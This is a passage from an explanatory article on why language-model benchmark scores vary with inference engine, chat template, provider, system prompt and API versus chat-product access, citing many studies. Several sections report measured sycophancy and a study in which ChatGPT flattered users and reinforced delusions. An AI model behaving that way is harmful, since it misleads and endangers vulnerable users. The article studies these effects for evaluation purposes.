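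| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | SGLang | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 61.9 |

The engine made almost no difference to Qwen3 30B's score, but the small DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on transformers. Most of that gap comes from default settings the researchers had not chosen.

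### What a server does to a request

The server first assembles the text that the model will read. Developers train chat models on conversations written as a single text, with markers showing who is speaking. A *chat template* puts the customer's messages into that form, and the model may behave quite differently if the template is wrong.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used engine. The test consisted of about 4,000 requests, many of which should have led to a *tool call*, a structured instruction to run some outside function. Moonshot AI's own endpoint had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The vLLM server produced 218.

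The main cause was that vLLM dropped a setting that Kimi K2's template needed. The setting adds a marker at the end of the prompt to open the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only settings that the template code declared by name, and the code did not declare this one. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template pasted into the prompt as literal text. After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

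When the server converts this text into tokens, the engine may add some of its own. Pape and colleagues had already applied the template and turned on Ollama's option for raw input, but Ollama still put an extra beginning-of-text token in front of each prompt. Removing that token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points and Llama's by 8.3.

The engine's defaults also affect how it picks each token of the reply. Ollama applies a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Mathematical working has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, so the penalty greatly reduces accuracy there. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. The gains from the two corrections probably overlap, since they add up to more than the whole gap.

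Finally, the server limits the length of the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, varying only this limit. Accuracy rose from 0.08% at 8 tokens to 93.18% at 1,024. The limit cut off every reply at 8 tokens and 59% of replies at 256, but the 256-token score is more misleading because 51.55% could pass for a mediocre model's real score. In a separate run with reasoning mode switched on, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Timeouts have a similar effect, because the harness stops waiting for a slow reply before the answer arrives.

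Readers often cannot check for these problems. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 papers from major conferences in 2023–2025 whose authors had run open models themselves but released no code. Only 36% of these papers named the engine.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Two servers with identical settings can still differ in their arithmetic. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with transformers on three small models at temperature 0. The scores were practically identical for the Llama and Gemma models. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, they differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures, which the researchers attribute to how vLLM carries out the calculations.

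A single server can also give different replies to the same prompt. On most commercial endpoints, this happens even at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to the number of other requests the server is handling.

Because computers round numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1234 rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, and some 16-bit formats are about this coarse. Each token requires sums with thousands of terms, so adding the terms in a different order slightly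 changes the model's probabilities.

The order of the additions depends on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together to save time. If the batch is large, each core of the GPU can do whole sums on its own. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, and the customer cannot see or control how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order was random because the parts of a GPU work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the cause in normal operation. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time.

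Most of these tiny differences have no visible effect. Occasionally, two tokens are almost equally probable and the difference determines which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply may change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

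The remedy is to use *batch-invariant* software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies were the same. But in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version, even after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM.

Later in September, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang engine based on this work. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that batch-invariant software is poorly suited to real services, because a fixed order of addition rules out many of the techniques that make GPUs fast. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) weakens that objection somewhat. Its method gave identical results at all twelve batch sizes tested, while the standard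 cuBLAS library's result changed at eleven of them. At a batch size of 32, the method also gave identical results on three types of GPU and added only a few percent to the time spent on matrix multiplication.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) rejects determinism as a goal and treats variation between replies as essential to these models. Evaluators have some reason to agree. A deterministic server would have given the same one of those 80 replies every time, and if that reply had contained a mistake, repeating the test would never have shown how often the model avoids it. Deterministic runs are useful for detecting changes on the server, but an average over several ordinary runs better estimates how often the model is right.

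Providers do not generally offer determinism. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, measured how much results varied across identical requests. At temperature 0, the variation disappeared for three of four models on the researchers' own hardware but persisted for gpt-oss-20b on an endpoint run by Groq. That fits the batching explanation, though something else on Groq's servers could be responsible.

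Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), tested twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size at temperature 0. Accuracy varied by up to nine points, according to *Instability Floors*. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers substantially reduced the variation.

These numerical effects can raise or lower scores, whereas a bad template or a repetition penalty that hurts mathematical working consistently lowers them. When Pape and colleagues switched off *prefix caching*, which reuses calculations for text the engine has already processed, the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score rose by 3.5 points on Ollama (seven more correct answers out of 198) and fell by 0.5 on llama.cpp (one fewer). Such changes should mostly cancel out over a larger benchmark, but a missing marker in the template lowers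 the score however many questions there are.

### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

Epoch AI tested endpoints that customers rent, whereas the experiments described so far mostly used servers that the researchers controlled. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, including gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2, and changed only the provider. It reached some providers directly and others through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform. Each score is an average of four runs. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted the question as wrong if they still failed.

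Scores differed between providers for every model, but by varying amounts. The most striking case was GLM-4.6, then a new model, on 15 providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, it scored around 80% on Together and on Fireworks' own API, but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points on 198 questions. Across all the models, Epoch AI found these problems:

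- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- Mancer, AtlasCloud and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned empty or incomplete replies that had not reached the length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Cerebras and one other provider had lower length limits than they advertised, so they cut off long replies.
- A few requests ran past the ten-minute timeout.
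- Occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it reached the limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI left out providers whose token limits were too low for a model to finish the test. Some replies from gpt-oss-120B, for example, need more than 32,000 tokens.

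Most items on this list are failures to deliver an answer, so GLM-4.6's scores may mostly show how reliable each provider was. Suppose the model gets 80% of questions right when it can finish its reply, and a share $f$ of the questions ends in failure. The score is then $0.8(1 - f)$, which drops to 40% when half the questions fail. Failures alone could produce the bottom scores, but only if more than half of the questions failed despite the retries. If attempts failed independently, about 84% of them would have to fail for half the questions to fail four times in a row. But failures tend to cluster, since an evaluator who has exceeded a provider's limit will probably still be over it a few seconds later. The harness may also accept an empty reply as a finished answer and not retry it.

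Scoring errors as wrong probably matters more for Mancer than for AtlasCloud. Epoch AI names Mancer among the providers mainly affected by refused requests, and an evaluator who sent requests more slowly might have got most of the answers. It lists AtlasCloud only for empty or incomplete replies, which almost any harness would mark wrong. Neither problem suggests that the model had become worse at science, but the averages can't rule that out, because a provider might also have rounded the weights or used a faulty template.

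Epoch AI published its data, so anyone can separate the share of questions answered from the accuracy on those answers. That accuracy may be too high, since the questions a model finishes may be easier than the rest, as happened with o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI wants its own public results to measure the model, so it repeats failed requests until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Counting errors as wrong answers makes more sense for a customer choosing a provider, because the provider's failures will affect them.

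Providers also served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common just after a release, when evaluators most want to publish scores.

### The format of the request

A provider may accept requests in more than one format. OpenAI's older Chat Completions format has become a common standard, and every provider in Epoch AI's survey offers an endpoint that accepts it. This lets an evaluator use one program for every model, but some features may be available only in a developer's own format. Anthropic, for example, supports only some of its features through its compatible endpoint.

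According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, when evaluators use its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the common format on tau-bench, where the model acts as a service agent for a simulated customer. Both companies are making claims about their own products and benefit if customers adopt their formats. MiniMax's figure in particular needs independent confirmation before anyone uses it to adjust a score.

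This kind of effect is plausible for tests with many turns. A reasoning model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and a harness that sends back only the visible replies would omit it. Moonshot AI now checks that requests to its thinking models include that reasoning.

### Faults on a developer's own servers

Using the developer's own endpoint avoids mistakes by other hosts, but developers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

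A routing error that began on 5 August sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others.

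Another fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers made unlikely tokens probable. English replies sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors. On the same day, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a compiler bug. At certain batch sizes, the bug sometimes caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to give completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests either fault affected.

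Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the problems. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that the routing error would have changed an ordinary benchmark score very little. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would reduce the average by 0.16 points. Even if it affected 16% of requests, the average would fall by 3.2 points, about one standard error on a test of 198 questions. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

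Many users had suspected Anthropic of serving a weaker model at busy times to save money. The company denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Its explanation includes enough technical detail to be credible, but outsiders cannot verify it from that detail alone.

### How Moonshot AI checks other hosts

When a developer publishes its weights, customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI responded to this problem with a public test of companies that serve Kimi K2. The version in the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends Moonshot AI's prompts to another provider's endpoint and compares the results with those from the official endpoint. The comparison covers whether each reply ended in a tool call and what the call contained.

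Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model from 15 November 2025. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot AI's official endpoint, 1,984 on its faster "Turbo" endpoint and 1,703 on Fireworks. All of these calls were well formed, so a check of validity alone would miss that the model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks than on the official endpoint.

Moonshot AI extended the project when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about came from wrong sampling settings, so its own endpoint now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. The company also found widespread differences between its endpoint and other providers'. The new verifier has six parts:

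- a check that the provider enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the other tests
- OCRBench, a quick test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the server prepares images
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems whose long answers can reveal memory bugs and damage from rounding
- the tool-call comparison
- a coding test with an agent, which Moonshot AI has not released because it depends on a special test environment

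A provider can compare its results with the official endpoint's scores, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025. The announcement gives no scores for other hosts, but Moonshot AI promises a public ranking of them. It also gives providers early access to models so they can fix problems before release. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is affordable for a hosting company but less so for a small research group.

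Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors. It has published most of the tests, so a provider that disagrees with its grade can repeat them. But the tool-call test measures agreement with Moonshot AI's endpoint, so a server that was better at deciding when to use a tool would be marked down for the difference.

### Choosing a reference endpoint

When endpoints give different scores, an evaluator needs to decide which endpoint to treat as the reference. The developer's own is the obvious choice, since the developer knows the correct template and settings and has a strong interest in using them. Epoch AI suggests that it could be used as the reference.

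However, that endpoint may run extra software alongside the weights. In the Kimi K2 case, 318 of the 1,325 tool calls on vLLM were still invalid after the template fixes. The vLLM project found that the model sometimes called tools that were not available in the current request. Moonshot AI's endpoint prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the names of available tools. The endpoint also rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls into the format that the model expects. Its perfect record therefore reflects both the weights and this extra software, which people who download the weights don't get. To support a claim about the weights alone, evaluators need to run them on a server they control, with a known engine and the developer's published template. The official endpoint is the right reference for a claim about what Moonshot AI's customers receive.

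Owners of private test sets keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but evaluators who test a model through an endpoint must send the questions to whoever runs it. The model's developer has the most to gain from seeing them. Epoch AI notes that developers' endpoints often have weaker data security guarantees than other providers' endpoints, so evaluators may prefer to avoid developers' endpoints for private benchmarks.

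With an open model, an evaluator can run a public benchmark on both the developer's endpoint and another host, and send the private questions to that host only if the scores agree. Epoch AI describes reproducing known scores on other hosts as laborious and costly. The public benchmark also has to resemble the private one. For example, the repaired vLLM server might have matched Moonshot AI's on multiple-choice questions even though a quarter of its tool calls still failed.

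Evaluators have fewer options with a closed model because they cannot run the weights themselves. Some cloud companies offer closed models under their own terms, as Amazon and Google do with Claude. In 2025, Anthropic's faults affected these platforms less. The routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, or 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the output corruption affected neither platform. During the last week of August, an evaluator would probably have got a more accurate score for Sonnet 4 from Amazon or Google than from Anthropic.

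## System prompts and the product around the model

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, which lets software send requests directly to an endpoint. Most people instead use a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the provider adds its own instructions, tools and settings. A score from one of these *access surfaces*, or routes to a model, may not hold on the other, even if both use the same weights.

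### What a chat product adds

| Addition | In the chat product | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider writes it and often hides it | The developer writes one or leaves it empty, but the provider may still add text |
| Tools, such as web search | The product may run them automatically | Usually off unless the developer asks for them |
| Memory and personal settings | Earlier chats and custom instructions can enter the prompt | The developer decides what the model receives |
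| Reasoning effort and sampling | The provider sets the defaults, though users can often choose a mode such as "Thinking" | The developer can change many of these settings |
| Filters | The provider may block or alter replies | Some may apply here too, out of the developer's sight |
| Output formatting | The user sees formatted text, sometimes with citations | The developer gets the raw reply |

The table is based on a longer list of layers in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). A product may also have a router.

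API users control more of these layers than chat users do, but not all of them. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 had access to the current date even with an empty system prompt, because OpenAI's servers insert the date. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November, as "always-on", so developers presumably can't switch it off.

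*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts from chat products, found that they deal mainly with how the product should operate, and much less with values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that vendors had published supported this finding.

According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on, and its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. According to an earlier copy of the page, the prompt includes the current date and an instruction to format code in Markdown. Wang and colleagues relied on publicly circulating copies of the ChatGPT and Gemini prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date.

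### Seven chat products and their APIs

Wang and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, published their comparison of the two surfaces in September 2026. They tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks between March and May. Six benchmarks were standard ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, which the researchers cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three were:

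- BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes (200 questions)
- AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge (200 questions)
- AITA, a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking (100 pairs of posts)

The AITA posts come from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each pair has an original post, whose author the forum judged to be in the right, and a version rewritten so that the author is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the author both times, so a high score means little sycophancy.

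The researchers' software typed each prompt into the chat website and sent the same text to the API. Once every session had the right model selected and the prompt ready, it submitted all the prompts within seconds of each other. The researchers ran every question five times and scored both sets of replies with the same program. They turned off memory, chat history and tools where they could. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both the website and the API, with a request not to search. The results therefore exclude most of the effects that memory and search might have on an ordinary user's answers.

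API scores were 3.4 points higher on average than scores in the chat products, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat products.

| System | API's lead in score (points) | Agreement between runs, API (%) | Agreement between runs, product (%) |
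|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

Nearly 40% of the average gap comes from AITA, which measures sycophancy rather than knowledge or skill. Without it, the mean of the published differences falls from 3.4 to 2.3 points. AITA also had the largest single gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat product, where it sided with both authors in more than half of the pairs. Some gaps went the other way. GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher in ChatGPT than through the API on each of HellaSwag (a test of common sense), BBQ and AITA.

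There was another large gap on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. The gap varied widely across the five runs. Its standard error of 4.9 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, but ordinary inconsistency in the model's answers would produce only about 3. Something probably changed between runs, such as the server or model that ChatGPT used, so 19 points may not be a stable estimate.

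The seven systems also ranked differently between the surfaces. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.07 on GSM8K. The API scores on GSM8K were all between 97.9% and 99.1%, a difference of about three questions, so even two sets of API runs might have ranked the systems differently.

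On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% in the chat product. The test had 133 questions, so Haiku's lead was about one question. These results are stronger evidence that Sonnet lost its advantage in the product than that Haiku was the better model there.

### Trying to reproduce the product through the API

API tests would still be a good substitute for product tests if an evaluator could make the API behave like the product by changing its settings. Wang and colleagues first tried this with the system prompt, adding the publicly circulated copy of the product's prompt to the start of each API request for five of the systems.

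The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the products. Its agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the products' 94.8%. The mean absolute gap in scores, which ignores which surface did better, barely changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A plain average of the 45 differences in the paper's results gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The researchers evidently calculated their figures another way, but neither calculation shows a real improvement.

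The signed average, which takes account of direction, changed much more. In the same 45 results, the products' average shortfall shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5. The prompts therefore moved the overall API average close to the products' average, but they changed individual scores by the wrong amounts, and these errors partly cancelled out. In the worst case, GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag scored 88.3% through the plain API and 91.3% in ChatGPT, but only 63.0% through the API with the copied prompt. Without that case, the shortfall still shrank from 3.6 points to 1.1.

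On AITA, the prompts had large effects in both directions:

| System | API (%) | API with copied prompt (%) | Chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The copied prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its score in ChatGPT. It made Gemini more sycophantic than the real product and made Opus less sycophantic, although the real Opus product was more sycophantic. The effect on BBQ, the stereotype test, was smaller. Opus fell from 97.1% to 92.8% with the prompt, near its 93.7% in the product, and the other four systems changed by less than 2 points.

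The researchers also tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag with different API settings for temperature and *top-p*, which limits the model's choice to the more probable tokens. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points.

They did not run these tests on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest, so the settings might matter more there. They also found that GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off scored 85.4% on WinoGrande through the API, 8.6 points below its score with reasoning. Less reasoning in ChatGPT could therefore plausibly explain up to about half of the 19-point gap, but probably not all of it.

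### How far the Stanford conclusion holds

The chat products and the API may not have used the same weights. Wang and colleagues matched each product to the closest API identifier they could find, but providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint answers a chat message. The identifier for GPT 5.3 Instant, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, is an alias. Some of the gap could come from different models, and no system prompt or sampling setting would remove that part. The system prompts were also circulated copies that may have been wrong, so the failure to reproduce the products is weaker evidence than it would be with the official prompts.

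The paper claims that switching surfaces can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5.0 points higher through the API than in the product. It did better through the API on all nine benchmarks, so the signed and absolute averages are the same. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both tested through the API, differed by an average of 4.5 points in absolute terms. GPT 5.4 Instant scored lower on eight benchmarks and 14.4 points higher on AITA, for a signed average of −1.3. Going back a version would have slightly raised the average score, so the 4.5 measures how much the two versions differed, not how much a user would lose by downgrading.

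Some details of the data collection are also unclear. The paper describes opening a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes sending all 200 BBQ questions in one session, so that later questions followed earlier ones. This probably did not cause the gap on BBQ, since a separate test with single-question chats gave almost the same scores for Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.3 Instant. However, in a check for differences between accounts, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on BBQ in the chat product, compared with 93.1% in the main experiment. If both figures are right and describe the same model, the product's score changed by about nine points between sets of runs, far more than the 1.5-point gap between surfaces reported for Sonnet on BBQ.

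These problems cast more doubt on the cause of the gap than on its existence. The same prompts, sent at almost the same time and marked in the same way, got lower average scores in all seven products than through the API. Someone who wants to know how well ChatGPT works does not need to know whether the cause is the weights, the prompt or something else. But no standard correction would turn an API score into a product score. Subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from Haiku's API score on AITA would still leave an estimate 25 points too high, and for GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag it would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

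### Larger gaps in tests of behaviour

Other studies have compared how models on the two surfaces treat users and dubious claims, and several found larger gaps than the Stanford team found on ability tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a troubled user. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded its replies for behaviour such as flattering the user, reinforcing delusions or recommending outside help.

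ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the product as through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the product than through the API, but the difference was smaller. An evaluator who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved its product between the two models, although the product did improve a lot.

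According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation describes the two API models as a way to test ChatGPT's behaviour, so developers had reason to expect the API and ChatGPT to behave alike. But both identifiers were "latest" aliases, and when the researchers retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Changes over time could therefore account for some of the gap. The study also had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and surface.

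Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings averaged 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where 13 of 15 replies were a bare 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. Three months earlier, its averages had been close, at 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim about 21 points higher on the web than through the API, while GPT-5.2 gave almost the same rating on both.

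A product can also change while its API stays the same. In late October 2025, Grok 4's web ratings ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, they had settled around 71, while its API ratings still averaged 24.8. In between, Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of it. The timing suggests that a new prompt caused the change, though xAI may also have changed something else.

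Refusals also differed. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web attempts but rated it 25 every time through the API. A test run only through the API would have missed the refusals. Since the study used only one disputed claim, it provides little evidence of how often such differences occur. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on personality questionnaires and found less hostility in answers through the API, although the authors had expected chat products to have the stronger safety restrictions.

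### Changing only the system prompt

Experiments on a single surface can isolate the effect of the system prompt, which comparisons of whole products can't do because other layers change too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models, changing only the date in the system prompt and trying every day of 2024. None of their multiple-choice questions depended on the date.

The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on the multiple-choice tests and reached 6.1 for gpt-oss-120B on GPQA. On GSM8K, where a small early change can affect the rest of the written working, the gap averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4. No date was consistently good or bad across models or benchmarks, so evaluators cannot fix the problem by choosing a favourable date. The researchers recommend removing the date where possible, or fixing it and reporting it with the score.

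Those gaps are between the two most extreme of 366 dates, so the difference between any two dates is usually much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the score, or about half a point for a score of 70%. Six wordings of the system prompt caused the same amount of variation. Changing the batch size caused slightly less, 0.61%.

The researchers also tested a dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 through the API for a week in December 2025, with an empty system prompt and temperature 0. Its scores varied by up to 4 points from day to day. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so the date inserted by OpenAI is a likely cause of the variation. However, the researchers could not control other changes on OpenAI's servers.

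A system prompt has a much larger effect when it determines whether the model answers in the right format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) had Microsoft's small phi-3.5-mini label internet comments as true or false examples of a category. Nearly every reply was valid when the system prompt allowed only those two words, but almost none were without the prompt or any solved examples. *Augur* (2026) reports a similar result for a model fine-tuned to recommend business decisions. The model scored 73% with the finished product's prompt and 0% with a generic one, because it then replied with actions that were not on the permitted list. The test had only 11 cases, but the failure makes sense because fine-tuning had tied the model's answer format closely to the product's prompt.

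The same prompt can help one model and harm another. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of following instructions over many turns, removing the system prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro's performance the most but improved Llama 4's by about 2% on one measure. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), a prompt that assigned a persona made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not necessarily make a comparison fair.

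*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined how system prompts change models' internal calculations, using 20 prompts and 17 models. Prompts that changed the calculations through more of a model's layers tended to change its behaviour more (a correlation of 0.76). This may help explain why one prompt can barely affect a score while another changes it considerably.

Not every test is sensitive to the prompt. *PersistBench* (2026) measures whether a model misuses what it remembers about a user, including by becoming sycophantic. It swapped a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's for ones modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, and found no systematic effect. This seems to conflict with the large changes on AITA, but the Stanford team compared a prompt with none, whereas *PersistBench* compared one product-style prompt with others from which it had cut instructions unrelated to the test. The *PersistBench*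 check also used only 50 samples, so it could have missed moderate effects.

### System prompts added by the test software

Evaluators may use a system prompt without writing one, because the harness can add it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's simple-evals uses different system prompts for different models. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get "You are a helpful assistant", and models based on ChatGPT get a different message. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a long prompt, while reasoning models get none. Groq's openbench harness uses the "helpful assistant" line, while EleutherAI's harness and the gpt-oss script add no system prompt for GPQA-Diamond.

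A model may receive a system prompt even when the evaluator doesn't supply one. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* notes that Qwen2.5 models have a default system prompt in their chat templates, while the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 recommend leaving the system prompt empty. The researchers followed each developer's recommendation and found that the default prompt generally gave the best results. This is a reasonable way to test each model as its developer intended, but it means that the models were not compared under identical instructions.

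Evaluators can sometimes reach a model only through a product, so they have to remove the product's prompt. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares four models as judges of counselling sessions, but the researchers' API account did not offer Claude Fable 5. They used it through Claude Code instead, disabled the tools and the coding prompt, and gave it the same counselling instructions as the other models. Because they had no API results for Fable 5, they could not separate the model's effect on the scores from Claude Code's.

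## Routing, fallback models and access tiers

When a safety filter flags a request for Claude Fable 5, Claude Code can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Kiuchi and colleagues, who used Fable 5 through Claude Code, verified which model had written each evaluation they accepted. Without such a check, an evaluator can publish a score under one model's name when another model wrote some of the answers.

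### Why a request goes to another model

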